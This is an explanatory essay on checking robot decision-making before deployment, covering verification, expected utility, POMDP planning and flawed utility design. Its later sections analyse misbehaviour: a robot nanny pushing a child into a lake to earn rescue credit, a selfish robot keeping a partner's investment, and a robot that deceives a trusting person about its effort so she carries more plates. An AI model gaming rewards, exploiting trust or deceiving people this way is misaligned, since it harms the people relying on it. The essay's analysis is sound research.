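# Verifying that a robot's decisions are trustworthy before it is deployed

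## What does it mean for a robot to be trustworthy, and what can be checked in advance?

Many industrial robots repeat a single motion that an engineer programmed in advance. A welding arm, for example, visits the same points in the same order on every car body, so an inspector who has watched a few cycles knows roughly what the next thousand will look like. A robot that looks after an elderly person at home cannot work like this. The person may be asleep or may have fallen, or a visitor may have left a suitcase in the hallway. Many times a day, the robot has to choose among several possible actions in circumstances that its makers never listed. The manufacturer, a regulator or the family still has to decide before it arrives whether those choices will be good enough. The methods for justifying that decision come mostly from robotics, software engineering and mathematical logic.

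*Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019) sorts machines by how they reach their decisions. An automatic machine carries out prescribed activities, perhaps with a few options that its designers fixed in advance. An adaptive machine adjusts its actions to feedback from its environment, as a gripper does when it tightens on a slipping cup. An autonomous machine decides using its current picture of the situation and goals stored in its software. One care robot may well contain all three, including an autonomous part that chooses between fetching the medicine and calling for help, and adaptive parts that keep the tray level.

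A robot "decides" in a fairly modest sense here. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, explains that people supply the robot's goals and planning algorithms, and the algorithms then generate subgoals as the situation requires. The care robot planned to push the suitcase aside because it was between the robot and the medicine, without anyone instructing it to do so.

Once a machine chooses, an inspector needs to know why it did something as well as what it did. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of two cars that break the speed limit. One has the wrong limit stored in its software. The other has worked out that speeding for a moment is the best way to avoid an accident. From the roadside they look identical, but the remedy for one is better information, while the other raises a question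 about priorities. (German law, they note, did not at the time permit speeding even to save a life, so the second car's priorities may also have been illegal ones.)

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a state of a person. Kuipers adopts a definition from earlier research, "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of another's behavior or intentions. A man who lets a robot take his weight as he climbs out of the bath accepts vulnerability because he will fall if the robot lets go.

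Trustworthiness is whatever about a robot would make a person's expectation of it correct, and a person can have that expectation even when the robot is not trustworthy. Kuipers mentions an experiment in which people over-trusted a robot in an emergency despite evidence that it was malfunctioning. People can also trust a robot too little, as when an owner leaves a sound robot unused out of fear. A survey of how people feel about a robot therefore measures their trust in it, but finding out whether it is trustworthy requires examining the robot itself.

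Fisher holds that trustworthiness has at least two parts. The first is reliability, which means that the robot works dependably and predictably. The second, which he calls "beneficiality", means that the robot is trying to help people and not to harm them. Only reliability needed attention in older machines such as lifts, which make no choices for or against their passengers. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) notes that trustworthiness in traditional systems often amounts to reliability.

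A robot can be reliable without being beneficial. Mousavi and colleagues give the example of the killer robot in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, which works extremely well, though people would prefer it to be unreliable given its aims. They also cite real autonomous systems that covertly polluted more than the law allowed. Such a system might run for years without a fault and still do harm, because its makers designed it to behave that way.

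A robot can also be beneficial without being reliable. Care-O-bot is a household robot that researchers have studied in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Fisher suggests that one could prove that such a robot will always try to wake the person in the house when it believes there is a fire, where "believes" means only that its software has recorded a fire. If the smoke sensor has failed when a fire starts, the robot still has this rule and the right priorities, but its software doesn't record the fire, so the robot doesn't try to wake the person.

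Fisher's account of a robot "trying" to help does not depend on the robot having good will. It relies on a rational agent, a component that stores goals and beliefs explicitly and selects actions by reasoning over them. An engineer can inspect the program to see what options the robot had and why it chose the one it did. Fisher claims that, in a suitably built robot, formal verification can increase confidence in beneficiality more than in reliability. Intentions are hard to establish in people, but this robot's "intentions" are a finite set of rules that a tool can work through. How reliably its hand holds a cup is harder to verify because it depends on friction, wear and how wet the cup is. This approach requires a rational agent, which many recent robots lack.

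The terms vary between authors. Fisher and colleagues, in their 2020 work on certification, call a system "reliable" if it makes good decisions in all situations, so their use of the term includes much of beneficiality. They leave open what a good decision is. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, defines trustworthiness by four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Fisher's division into reliability and beneficiality is coarser, but it helps in planning checks because the two can fail separately and checking them means examining different parts of the machine.

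### Verification, validation and specification

An engineer can check a robot against a specification, but not for helpfulness as such. A specification is a requirement stated precisely enough that an observation or a proof can settle whether the robot meets it. Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that those requirements are the right ones for the people and the place concerned. Fisher explains the difference with an old pair of questions, "are we building the system right?" for verification and "are we building the right system?" for validation.

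Chance (2023) insists that a specification has to come before verification and be separate from it. Otherwise, a developer could specify whatever the robot happens to do and then verify that the robot does it, which would be correct but useless.

*Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) gives a small example, a domestic robot that serves one person on a single open-plan floor. The robot must serve her within a time limit, coordinate this with recharging its battery at a fixed station, and avoid colliding with her. An engineer can check all of these requirements once the numbers are filled in. The robot may also vary its maximum speed, and the analysis is meant to show how quickly it can serve at a given speed and how much battery it needs in reserve.

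Suppose the robot passes verification at a high speed setting. It serves on time, its battery never runs out and it never touches anyone. But the woman it serves walks with a frame, and she is so alarmed by the robot rushing past that she stops getting out of her chair. Verification would not have found this problem, because no requirement covers it. User trials might have, and Fisher lists validation by users among the typical methods of validation, along with physical testing and test scenarios.

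Kuipers gives a more extreme example from the film *Robot & Frank*. An eldercare robot assigned to promote an old man's activity and health helps him resume his career as a jewel thief. Frank becomes busier and healthier, so the robot would pass verification against its instructions. It fails validation because whoever wrote the instructions left out what a human carer would have taken for granted.

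Fisher asks in a set of slides where requirements come from in practice, and answers, "They don't!" Verifiers may instead be asked whether the robot is safe, usable or nice, and somebody then has to extract formal statements from a mixture of safety rules, ethics, regulations, security needs and personal preferences. Farrell and colleagues contrast the requirement to avoid collisions with pedestrians with the requirement to be polite and let people pass when that is culturally appropriate. They count defining such properties among the open difficulties for systems that learn, and they want social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements to be included alongside functional ones. A successful verification is less informative when more of what people care about resembles politeness rather than collision avoidance.

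### What the check is a check of

A specification constrains a robot's behaviour, which comes from its policy, the mapping from its observations to its actions. Programmers can write a policy by hand as a set of rules. In Care-O-bot, for example, groups of high-level rules define each behaviour, and the people in the house can add new behaviours through an interface, so the policy can change after delivery. A planned policy computes its actions afresh each time. It uses a model of what each action would bring about to search for a good course of action, often by comparing expected utilities, which are the average values of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A training procedure produces a learned policy without anyone writing its rules, by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs resemble human demonstrations or earn a high reward.

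The most ambitious learned policies at present are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

At time $t$, the observation $o_t$ consists of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction in words $\ell_t$ and the state of the robot's body $q_t$, such as its joint angles. The output $A_t$ is a short sequence of the next $H$ actions. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible sequence, so the same observation can lead to different movements.

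Developers build these models by taking a network already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot data. The name dates from RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed robot actions as text, and most recent models have between three and seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Their appeal is that they can apply what they have learned to new situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils and now has to pick up blue ones, ideally without anyone having to collect new demonstrations and start again. Kadam and Parsa describe a 2025 model that carried out long cleaning tasks in homes absent from its training data, but they also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

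A person who has to approve the robot can read a rule about fires, but she cannot usefully read several billion parameters. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise, because explicit symbolic decision-making is often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine learning typically copes better with scale. The distinction is also becoming less clear. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code, and that no details of the method are public. Code is readable, but if a learned model writes it while the robot is working, it does not exist yet when somebody approves the robot.

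### Evidence before deployment, and what it presupposes

Before the robot enters the house, its makers can offer several kinds of evidence. A proof shows logically that the robot's program, or a mathematical model of it, meets the specification in every case the model covers. In a test, engineers run the real robot in selected situations and record whether it meets the requirement in those. In a simulation, they run a computer model of the robot in simulated situations, which lets them try far more situations, including some too dangerous to stage. An assurance case is a structured argument that combines such results to support the claim that the robot is acceptable for a stated use.

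Mousavi and colleagues think that none of these methods is enough by itself, and Farrell and colleagues describe a case that shows how they can be combined. A robot in Bristol hands table legs to a person as they assemble a table together, and the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure must all be right before the handover. The researchers applied formal verification, simulation-based testing and experiments with the physical robot to this task, then used results from one method to correct the models or requirements in the others.

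All of this evidence depends on a stated requirement and a description of the world in which the requirement has to hold. Many specifications make this explicit in what Farrell and colleagues call assumption/guarantee form, where the system guarantees certain things provided that others are true. The assumptions in the 2016 domestic study include a floor represented as a grid, one person and a fixed charging station. The study's results apply to a real flat to the extent that the flat matches those assumptions, and they do not cover a toddler or a flight of stairs. Engineers call the conditions under which a system should work reliably its "operational design domain". Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems work within such limits, and say this is often a sensible engineering choice. The limits are hard to set for a household because it may contain adults, children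 and pets.

The description can be wrong from the start. In one of the workshop's case studies, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that catches space debris and checked them by several methods. Experiments on a physical testbed then exposed gaps between requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do. A description can also go out of date. Farrell and colleagues warn that earlier verification results can become invalid if a system operates outside its original assumptions, which might happen to a care robot if the family gets a dog.

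## How does a robot choose an action by expected utility?

A robot with a planned policy needs a rule for ranking the actions open to it. The usual rule comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Kuipers quotes it from the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: "a rational agent should choose the action that maximizes the agent's expected utility". Written out, the chosen action $a^*$ is

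$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} EU(a \mid e), \qquad EU(a \mid e) = \sum_{s'} P(\text{Result}(a) = s' \mid a, e)\; U(s').$$

Here $a$ stands for an action the robot could take, and $e$ for the evidence available to it, such as camera images and a map of the flat. Each $s'$ is a state of the world that might result. $P(\text{Result}(a) = s' \mid a, e)$ is the probability that action $a$ produces state $s'$, given the evidence, and the utility $U(s')$ is a number for how good that state would be. For each action, the robot's software multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. The expression $\arg\max$ denotes the action with the largest total.

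### A worked example

The following example is invented. A care robot is carrying a hot drink towards a doorway from which a person may step. It can go straight on, or wait until the way is clearly free. Delivering the drink on time is worth 10. Waiting is worth 6, because the drink arrives late, and it carries no risk. A collision costs 500. If $p$ is the probability that going ends in a collision, then

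$$EU(\text{go}) = 10(1-p) - 500p = 10 - 510p, \qquad EU(\text{wait}) = 6.$$

Going is better when $10 - 510p$ is more than 6, which means when $p$ is below 4/510, or about 0.0078.

Suppose the robot's software estimates $p$ at 0.005. Going is then worth 7.45, so the robot goes. If the true probability is 0.01, going is worth only 4.9 and the robot should have waited. The software calculated correctly, and its estimate was wrong by only half a percentage point. Over 200 trips, the expected number of collisions is two, rather than the one implied by the estimate.

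The choice is just as sensitive to the utilities. If a collision has a utility of −1,000, going has an expected utility of $10 - 1010p$. Waiting is always worth 6, so the threshold falls to about 0.0040, and the robot now waits at an estimate of 0.005, where before it went. The table shows what the robot does in each case.

| Probability of a collision | Value of going if a collision costs 500 | Value of going if a collision costs 1,000 |
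|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 8.47 (go) | 6.97 (go) |
| 0.005 | 7.45 (go) | 4.95 (wait) |
| 0.010 | 4.90 (wait) | −0.10 (wait) |

In both columns, an on-time delivery is better than a late one and a late one is better than a collision, so the order of the outcomes does not settle what the robot should do. Russell and Song point out in *Rational Decisions*, a set of slides for a university AI course, that order is enough for worst-case reasoning, which compares only the worst result of each action. But a robot that reasoned this way would wait at every doorway where a collision was possible. Averaging lets it get through most doorways, but someone must decide how bad a collision is compared with a late drink. With a penalty of 500, one collision is as bad as about 128 late drinks.

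The case for averaging rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences among risky options meet a few consistency conditions, there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Kuipers warns in *Trust and Cooperation* that this may not be the utility function given in the problem statement. The theorem supports choosing by expected utility, but it gives no reason to think that 500 is the right number for a collision.

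### What there is to check

Anyone checking a decision made by expected utility has five things to examine: the options the robot compared, the evidence it had, the probabilities, the utilities, and whether it chose the option with the highest expected utility.

The doorway robot compared only two options. Suppose it could also announce itself and roll on slowly, which makes the delivery worth 9 and cuts the risk of a collision to a tenth of its previous value. If a collision has a utility of −500 and the true $p$ is 0.01, this option has an expected utility of about 8.5, compared with 6 for waiting and 4.9 for going. A robot without this option could make a poor choice even if it maximised expected utility perfectly over the options it had.

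Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, measured how much the options a planner considers affect the performance of a simulated delivery robot that has to reach a moving person in a crowd. One version of the planner fixed a path first and then chose only how fast to drive along it. The other chose steering and speed together. Both had the same sensors, utilities and computing time. They did about equally well in sparse crowds. In the densest crowds, the path-first planner's rate of reaching its target safely was 31 percentage points lower and it took 44% longer, since slowing down is not much help when a robot needs to steer around someone.

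The evidence affects the choice through the probabilities. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, separate two kinds of uncertainty that the single term $P$ covers:

$$P(s' \mid a, e) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid e)\; P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The first factor is the probability that the world is in state $s$, given the evidence. The second is the probability that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$. At the doorway, the chance that someone is about to step out might be 0.05 and the chance of hitting that person 0.1, which gives the estimate of 0.005. If the robot arrives at lunchtime, when the chance of someone stepping out is 0.1, the true chance of a collision is 0.01. An inspector who knew only that $p$ was wrong could not tell whether to improve the robot's knowledge of the household or its model of its brakes.

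### Choosing over time

A delivery takes many actions, and an action that is good now may lead to trouble later. *Generalized Object Search* (2023) writes the utility of a course of action as a discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ (a penalty if negative). The discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a collision penalty of 500 twenty steps ahead counts as only about 179 now. The discount factor therefore helps set the robot's priorities, so a checker should examine it along with the utilities.

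Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, survey the standard way of planning when the robot cannot see everything that matters. The robot keeps a belief $b$, which is a list of the possible states with a probability for each. The value of an action is then

$$Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(b_o, a').$$

$R(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $o$ is a possible next observation, and $b_o$ is the robot's belief after that observation. The formula adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. If the task has a last step, the second term is zero at that step.

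Under this formula, a robot may spend time gathering information. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for finding the tiger, and −1 for each time the agent listens. Listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. After the agent has listened once, opening the more promising door still has an expected reward of −6.5, so it is better to listen again. If the second result agrees with the first, the agent can be about 97% sure, and the expected reward for opening the door rises to about 6.7. A car that slows at a junction to see what a pedestrian will do is likewise trading time for information.

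The robot has to compare far more plans as it looks further ahead, because each plan must state what to do after every possible observation. The tiger puzzle has 3 possible plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Software can discard many of these plans, but Lauri and colleagues still recommend exact methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states. Kurniawati (2021) recounts in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* that many considered this kind of planning impractical for robots until approximate methods based on random sampling improved after 2000. These methods simulate a sample of possible futures and average the results.

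Sampling adds error even when the probabilities and utilities are right. Suppose the robot's model has the correct $p$ at the doorway, 0.01, but the planner runs only 100 simulations of going. About 37% of such batches contain no collision, and in those cases the planner values going at 10 and the robot goes when it should wait. With tens of thousands of simulations this would almost never happen. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, run up to 60,000 at once on a graphics processor. But these simulations are spread across many actions and later situations, so the sample may still miss a rare accident several steps ahead.

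### Where the numbers come from

According to Lauri and colleagues, the probabilities in such planners come from an expert or from data collected before planning. Gupta and colleagues give their robot a fixed list of destinations and a model of how people walk towards a destination. When the robot first sees a person, it treats all the destinations as equally likely, then raises the probability of those that best explain how the person moves. This works well if the person is heading for a place on the list. If she stops to look for her glasses, the software still has to divide its probability among the listed destinations, even though all of them are wrong.

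Designers often set utilities by hand. Gupta and colleagues' robot is rewarded for reaching its target and penalized for each step, for emergency braking and for coming too close to a person. The last penalty applies only while the robot is moving, which reflects a view that a stationary robot is not at fault when someone walks into it. Baum and colleagues show how designers can tune utilities for a hospital robot that either answers patients' requests or recharges. If the reward for resuscitating a patient is larger than the penalty for an empty battery, the robot will drain its battery to save a life. But they also describe cases where no choice of utilities seems to produce the right action, and they argue for adding explicit constraints.

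Another method is elicitation, which means working out the numbers from what people say about their preferences. An interviewer could ask the woman who gets the drink what is the largest risk of a collision she would accept to have it on time. If she answers one in 500, and the values of 10 and 6 are right for her, then a collision must have a value of −1,990 for the two expected utilities to be equal. That is almost four times as bad as in the example. However, psychologists have strong evidence that people's choices among risks depart systematically from expected utility, so a differently worded question might produce a different number.

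Designers can also infer utilities from what people do. *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) mentions inverse reinforcement learning as a relevant technique for working out people's goals. The technique searches for a utility function that would make the observed behaviour a good choice, but usually many functions fit. Suppose a human carer goes through the doorway when the risk of collision is 0.003 and waits when it is 0.01. If she values the delivery at 10 when she goes and 6 when she waits, her behaviour is consistent with any collision penalty between about 390 and 1,320. Penalties of 500 and 1,000 both fall in that range, yet they lead to opposite choices at a risk of 0.005. More demonstrations would narrow the range only if some involved risks between 0.003 and 0.01, and carers try to avoid such close calls.

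People's stated choices can serve the same purpose. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers discusses the Moral Machine, an online survey in which participants decided whether a driverless car should hit pedestrians or crash and kill its passengers. The researchers inferred how much utility participants attached to features of the possible victims. They assumed that participants were maximising expected utility, which the psychological evidence calls into question.

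None of these methods specifies whose welfare utility should measure. Kuipers (2016) writes that utility could in principle cover the welfare of everyone in society, but that designers typically use the agent's own expected reward because it is far easier to evaluate. A robot designed this way can sometimes increase its expected reward by exploiting people's trust. In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (2022), Yun, Oren and Croitoru call designing a suitable utility function for a robot among people "(surprisingly) difficult".

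### Decisions made in a second

Building one good model can take a lot of work. Kuipers describes how doctors use decision analysis, which applies the expected-utility rule to a patient's treatment. Before anyone can calculate, an expert has to list the possible outcomes, an extensive literature search has to supply the probabilities, and long interviews with the patient have to establish the utilities. Afterwards, the analysts have to do a sensitivity analysis, varying the uncertain numbers to see whether the recommendation changes. The table for the doorway is a very small sensitivity analysis.

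Kuipers concludes that this process is not feasible for urgent decisions, though it can help people judge afterwards whether a quick decision was justified. For the decision itself, he favours stored rules and past cases that software can match quickly to the situation.

A robot at a doorway may have a second to decide. A computer can calculate the expected utilities of two actions in a tiny fraction of that time, so the hard part is building the model. Before the robot sets off, its designers have to choose the possible outcomes, their utilities and the method for estimating probabilities, and they can also do the sensitivity analysis. If they are sure only that a collision's utility is between −1,000 and −500, the robot should go when $p$ is below 0.0040 and wait when it is above 0.0078. Between those values, the right choice depends on the exact utility of a collision, which is unknown,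 and the designers can decide in advance that the robot should wait.

Gupta and colleagues' planner is evidence that Kuipers's conclusion is too strong for narrow tasks. While the robot carries out one movement, the planner simulates possible futures for the next, and when time runs out the robot takes the action with the highest estimated value. This is possible because the designers had already reduced the crowd to positions, speeds and destinations. A home contains much more that could matter, and a robot that meets something new can't ask for a review of the research on it.

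### Which robots calculate it

Some robots calculate expected utility explicitly, at least approximately. Lauri and colleagues' survey covers applications in navigation, autonomous driving, searching for objects and people, grasping, working with people and coordinating several robots. Newer planners are at an earlier stage, with Gupta and colleagues testing theirs in simulation and Hoerger and colleagues testing theirs on three benchmark problems. When a planner calculates expected utility explicitly, an inspector can read the list of actions and the utilities, and can rerun a decision with different numbers.

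Planners also differ in when they calculate expected utility. An offline planner works out a policy in advance that gives an action for every belief, and the robot then looks up its action. An inspector can therefore examine the choices before the robot is deployed. An online planner calculates only for the robot's current belief. This makes larger problems manageable, but the inspector has to judge the planning procedure without a complete list of its decisions.

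Many robots are trained to choose actions without calculating expected utility. In reinforcement learning, developers train a network to earn a high reward, so their utilities shape the network during training. The trained network can then turn an observation directly into an action without listing or weighing outcomes. A vision-language-action model trained only to imitate demonstrations has no explicit utility function even during training. It reflects the demonstrators' priorities to the extent that it has copied their behaviour correctly.

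Some systems combine the approaches and use a trained network to estimate the value of situations the planner can't simulate in time. Gupta and colleagues warn that these estimates depend on the training data and may get worse in rare or safety-critical situations. An inspector can still read the utilities for the part the planner simulates. In a network that maps camera images straight to movements, she may find no separate figure to correct for the risk at the doorway or the utility of a collision.

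## Why can a robot that maximises utility correctly still be untrustworthy?

Suppose an inspector reruns a planner's decisions and finds that it used accurate probabilities and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. She has good evidence that the planner is reliable, but does not yet know whether its choices serve people, because that depends on the utilities. Utilities that each look sensible can still lead to terrible behaviour when a robot maximises them.

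### Utilities that ignore who caused what

Yun and colleagues describe a robot nanny looking after a child near a lake. A rescued child has a utility of 0.5, and a child in the water has a utility of −0.2, which is small because the child will not necessarily drown. If the robot leaves the child on the shore, it gets 0. If it pushes the child in and then pulls it out, it gets −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. A robot that is confident it can rescue the child will therefore push, and if it adds up utilities over time, it gains another 0.3 with every repeat.

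The robot nanny has calculated correctly. Its designers assigned utilities to states of the world, and "rescued" is the same state whether the child slipped into the water or the robot pushed the child in. A parent who read the list of utilities might well approve it, since a rescued child is better off than one still in the water.

One repair is to score whole histories instead of single states. Yun and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. The first simply averages the utilities of all the states in the history. The other two are

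$$\sigma_{\text{blame}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(0, u(w_i)), \qquad \sigma_{\text{occ}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\min(0, u(w_i))}{c_i}.$$

Here $u(w_i)$ is the utility of the state at step $i$, and $k$ is the number of bad states in the whole history. If $k$ is 0, the score is 0. Both sums ignore good states, so a rescue earns no credit. They also start at step 1, not step 0, so the robot takes no blame for the state in which it found the child. The occurrence-based rule, $\sigma_{\text{occ}}$, also divides the utility of each bad state by $c_i$, the number of times that state has occurred so far. Here are some of the scores for a child who starts in the water.

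| History | Average | Blame rule | Occurrence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the water | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| In the water, left there while the rescuer goes home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| In the water, rescued | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| In the water, rescued, pushed in | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| In the water, rescued, pushed in, rescued | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Averaging gives the same score, 0.15, to a single rescue and to a rescue followed by a push and another rescue, so the robot no longer gains from the extra push but has no reason to avoid it. Under the other two rules, the push lowers the score, and the second rescue does not make up the loss. But under these rules, a robot that finds a child in the water scores 0 before it acts and still scores 0 after a rescue, so its only incentive is to avoid the penalty for going home.

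Yun and colleagues list properties that a good scoring rule should have and report which rules lack them.

| Property | What it requires | Rules reported to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | Later events never make up for earlier harm | Average |
| Loss conservation | Events that lower a score do not score above zero by themselves | Average |
| Redundancy | Repeating the same events has less effect each time | Average, blame |
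| Independence | States outside the history make no difference | None |
| Decreasing benefits | Each further gain is smaller | Average |
| Increasing losses | Each further loss is larger | All three |
| Zero initialisation | A single state scores zero | Average |
| Value initialisation | A single state scores its own utility | Blame, occurrence |

A ninth property, weak additivity, requires that a good state never lowers the score and a bad state never raises it. No rule can satisfy all nine, because zero initialisation and value initialisation contradict each other for any state with non-zero utility.

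The occurrence rule does best in this comparison, but its formula has a fault that the published scores do not reveal, because all of those histories begin with the child in the water. If the child begins safely on land, one push and rescue scores −0.20. A second push and rescue raises the score to −0.15, because the formula now divides by two bad states and counts the second push at half weight. Never pushing still scores best, at 0, but a robot that had already pushed the child in once could improve its score by doing it again, which non-recovery should rule out.

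A defender of expected utility can reply that the designers described the states badly. The theory lets them distinguish "in the water because the robot pushed" from "in the water because the child slipped" and give the former a utility of −100, so that the nanny would never push. This is correct, but the robot's software must then work out what caused each outcome. Suppose the nanny leaves the garden gate open and the child wanders down to the lake. The penalty for pushing does not apply. The blame rule does not settle whether the robot is at fault either, because it blames the robot for every bad state after the first, even one where the child jumps in. Yun and colleagues present their rules as preliminary and point to research that defines blame through causal models or through the probability that the harm could have been prevented. Designers could also forbid pushing outright, and such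 constraints are one way to make a robot's decisions checkable.

### Utilities that reward breaking trust

A robot may identify causes perfectly and still have utilities that put its own reward, or its owner's, ahead of the people it deals with. Kuipers's lecture slides, *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, illustrate this with a standard game from economics. Alice has \$10 and Bob has \$5. Alice can keep her money or invest it with Bob, who turns the combined \$15 into \$40. Bob then either shares the \$40 equally or keeps it all.

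| Choices | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice withholds | 10 | 5 |
| Alice invests, Bob shares | 20 | 20 |
| Alice invests, Bob keeps | 0 | 40 |

Suppose Bob is a robot whose utility is its own money. Once Alice has invested, Bob gets \$40 if it keeps the money and \$20 if it shares, so it keeps the money. If Alice can work this out, she expects to get nothing back and doesn't invest. They end up with \$15 between them instead of \$40. Bob is worse off too, because it gets \$5 when it would have got \$20 if Alice could have relied on it to share. Kuipers adds that ordinary people typically do better in such games than the theory predicts for selfish players.

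In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Kuipers concludes that cooperation makes people vulnerable to their partners, and that a partner with a selfish utility function will exploit that vulnerability whenever doing so increases its utility. People then stop trusting and cooperation ends, along with the gains that made exploitation attractive. He expects the same from robots that drive among us or care for our parents.

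An obvious reply is that the problem comes from Bob's selfishness rather than from maximising utility. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty $c$ from Bob's utility whenever it breaks the norm of sharing. Keeping is then worth $40 - c$ and sharing is still worth 20. If $c$ is more than 20, Bob shares and Alice can safely invest, even though Bob still maximises expected utility.

Making Bob care about everyone equally is a harder way to get the same result. If its utility is the total amount of money, sharing and keeping are both worth 40, and Bob has no reason to prefer either. The designers have to add something else, such as a dislike of inequality or the assumption that an extra dollar matters more to somebody who has none.

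Alice also needs a way to find out whether her Bob is trustworthy. If she cares only about her own money and thinks Bob will share with probability $q$, investing is worth $20q$ to her, so she should invest only if $q$ is above one half. If a trustworthy Bob cannot show her that it is trustworthy, it gets \$5, the same as a selfish Bob.

Kuipers accepts part of the reply. In *Trust and Cooperation*, he changes the utilities in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two captured criminals must separately decide whether to testify. If both stay silent, each gets a year in jail. If both testify, each gets three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other gets four years. Each prisoner gets less time by testifying, whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners both testify. Kuipers counts each year in jail as −1, then adds 1 to a player's utility for staying silent and subtracts 1 for testifying.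 Staying silent is now better whatever the other prisoner does. It gives 0 rather than −1 if the other stays silent, and −3 rather than −4 if the other testifies.

However, Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, admits that adding rewards and penalties for trustworthiness is not robust to the values chosen. In his game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets 0. With the same adjustment of plus or minus 1, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 either way and no longer has an incentive to cooperate. An adjustment of this size has almost no effect in the game with Alice and Bob, where Bob still gets 39 for keeping and 21 for sharing. A penalty of 21 would be enough there, but it would fail if the stakes doubled. A checker would therefore have to compare the penalty with the largest temptation the robot could meet, not the typical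 one.

Another way to make cooperation pay is to repeat the game. Suppose Alice and Bob get fresh money every round and Alice never invests again after Bob has kept hers. Bob then compares 20 in every round with 40 now and 5 in every later round. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per round, sharing is better when

$$\frac{20}{1-\gamma} > 40 + \frac{5\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma > \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57.$$

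A selfish robot with enough patience will therefore share. But if both players know which round is the last, Bob will keep the money in that round, so Alice will not invest in it. Bob then has no future investment to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kuipers objects that real life seldom consists of endless repetitions of one game. A care robot may deal with a visitor only once, or with a confused patient who will not remember what it did.

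His main answer to the reply is that designers tend to fall back on the agent's own reward because it is easy to evaluate, while the more sophisticated proposals require a lot of knowledge and computation. Counting everyone's welfare also has problems, since it can favour helping distant strangers over caring for one's family and can justify repellent acts by their good results. A maximising robot could still be trustworthy, but an inspector who is told that its utilities include other people's welfare should ask to see how it is included, and what was left out to make the calculation fast enough.

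### Robots that use people's assumptions about them

A robot can exploit people's trust by misleading them. People watching a robot often assume that its actions reveal its objective and what it can do. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) worked out how a utility-maximising robot would act if it could predict this assumption. They call a person "trusting" if she assumes that the robot acts as it would if she already knew its objective. This is narrower than defining trust as accepting vulnerability, but a person who is trusting in this sense can still be misled.

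In their example, a person and a robot are setting a table. Each has two chances to bring up to two plates, and they cannot both carry at the same time. Each gets a reward of 1 for every plate on the table, but carrying $u$ plates in one trip takes effort, which reduces the robot's reward by $0.2u^2$ and the person's by $0.25u^2$. A straightforward robot brings two plates on each trip, which puts four on the table. The robot's reward is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, and the person, who carries nothing, gets 4.

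A robot that plans around a trusting person brings one plate on the first trip and none on the second. A second plate on the first trip would add 1 to the robot's reward and subtract three times its effort parameter, so a straightforward robot would leave that plate behind only if the parameter were above one third. After seeing the single plate, the person reasonably concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates herself, but the parameter is actually 0.2. The table now has three plates, the robot's reward has risen to 2.8, and hers has fallen to 2. The robot deceives her without being programmed to, because bringing a single plate is its best action given an accurate model of how she learns.

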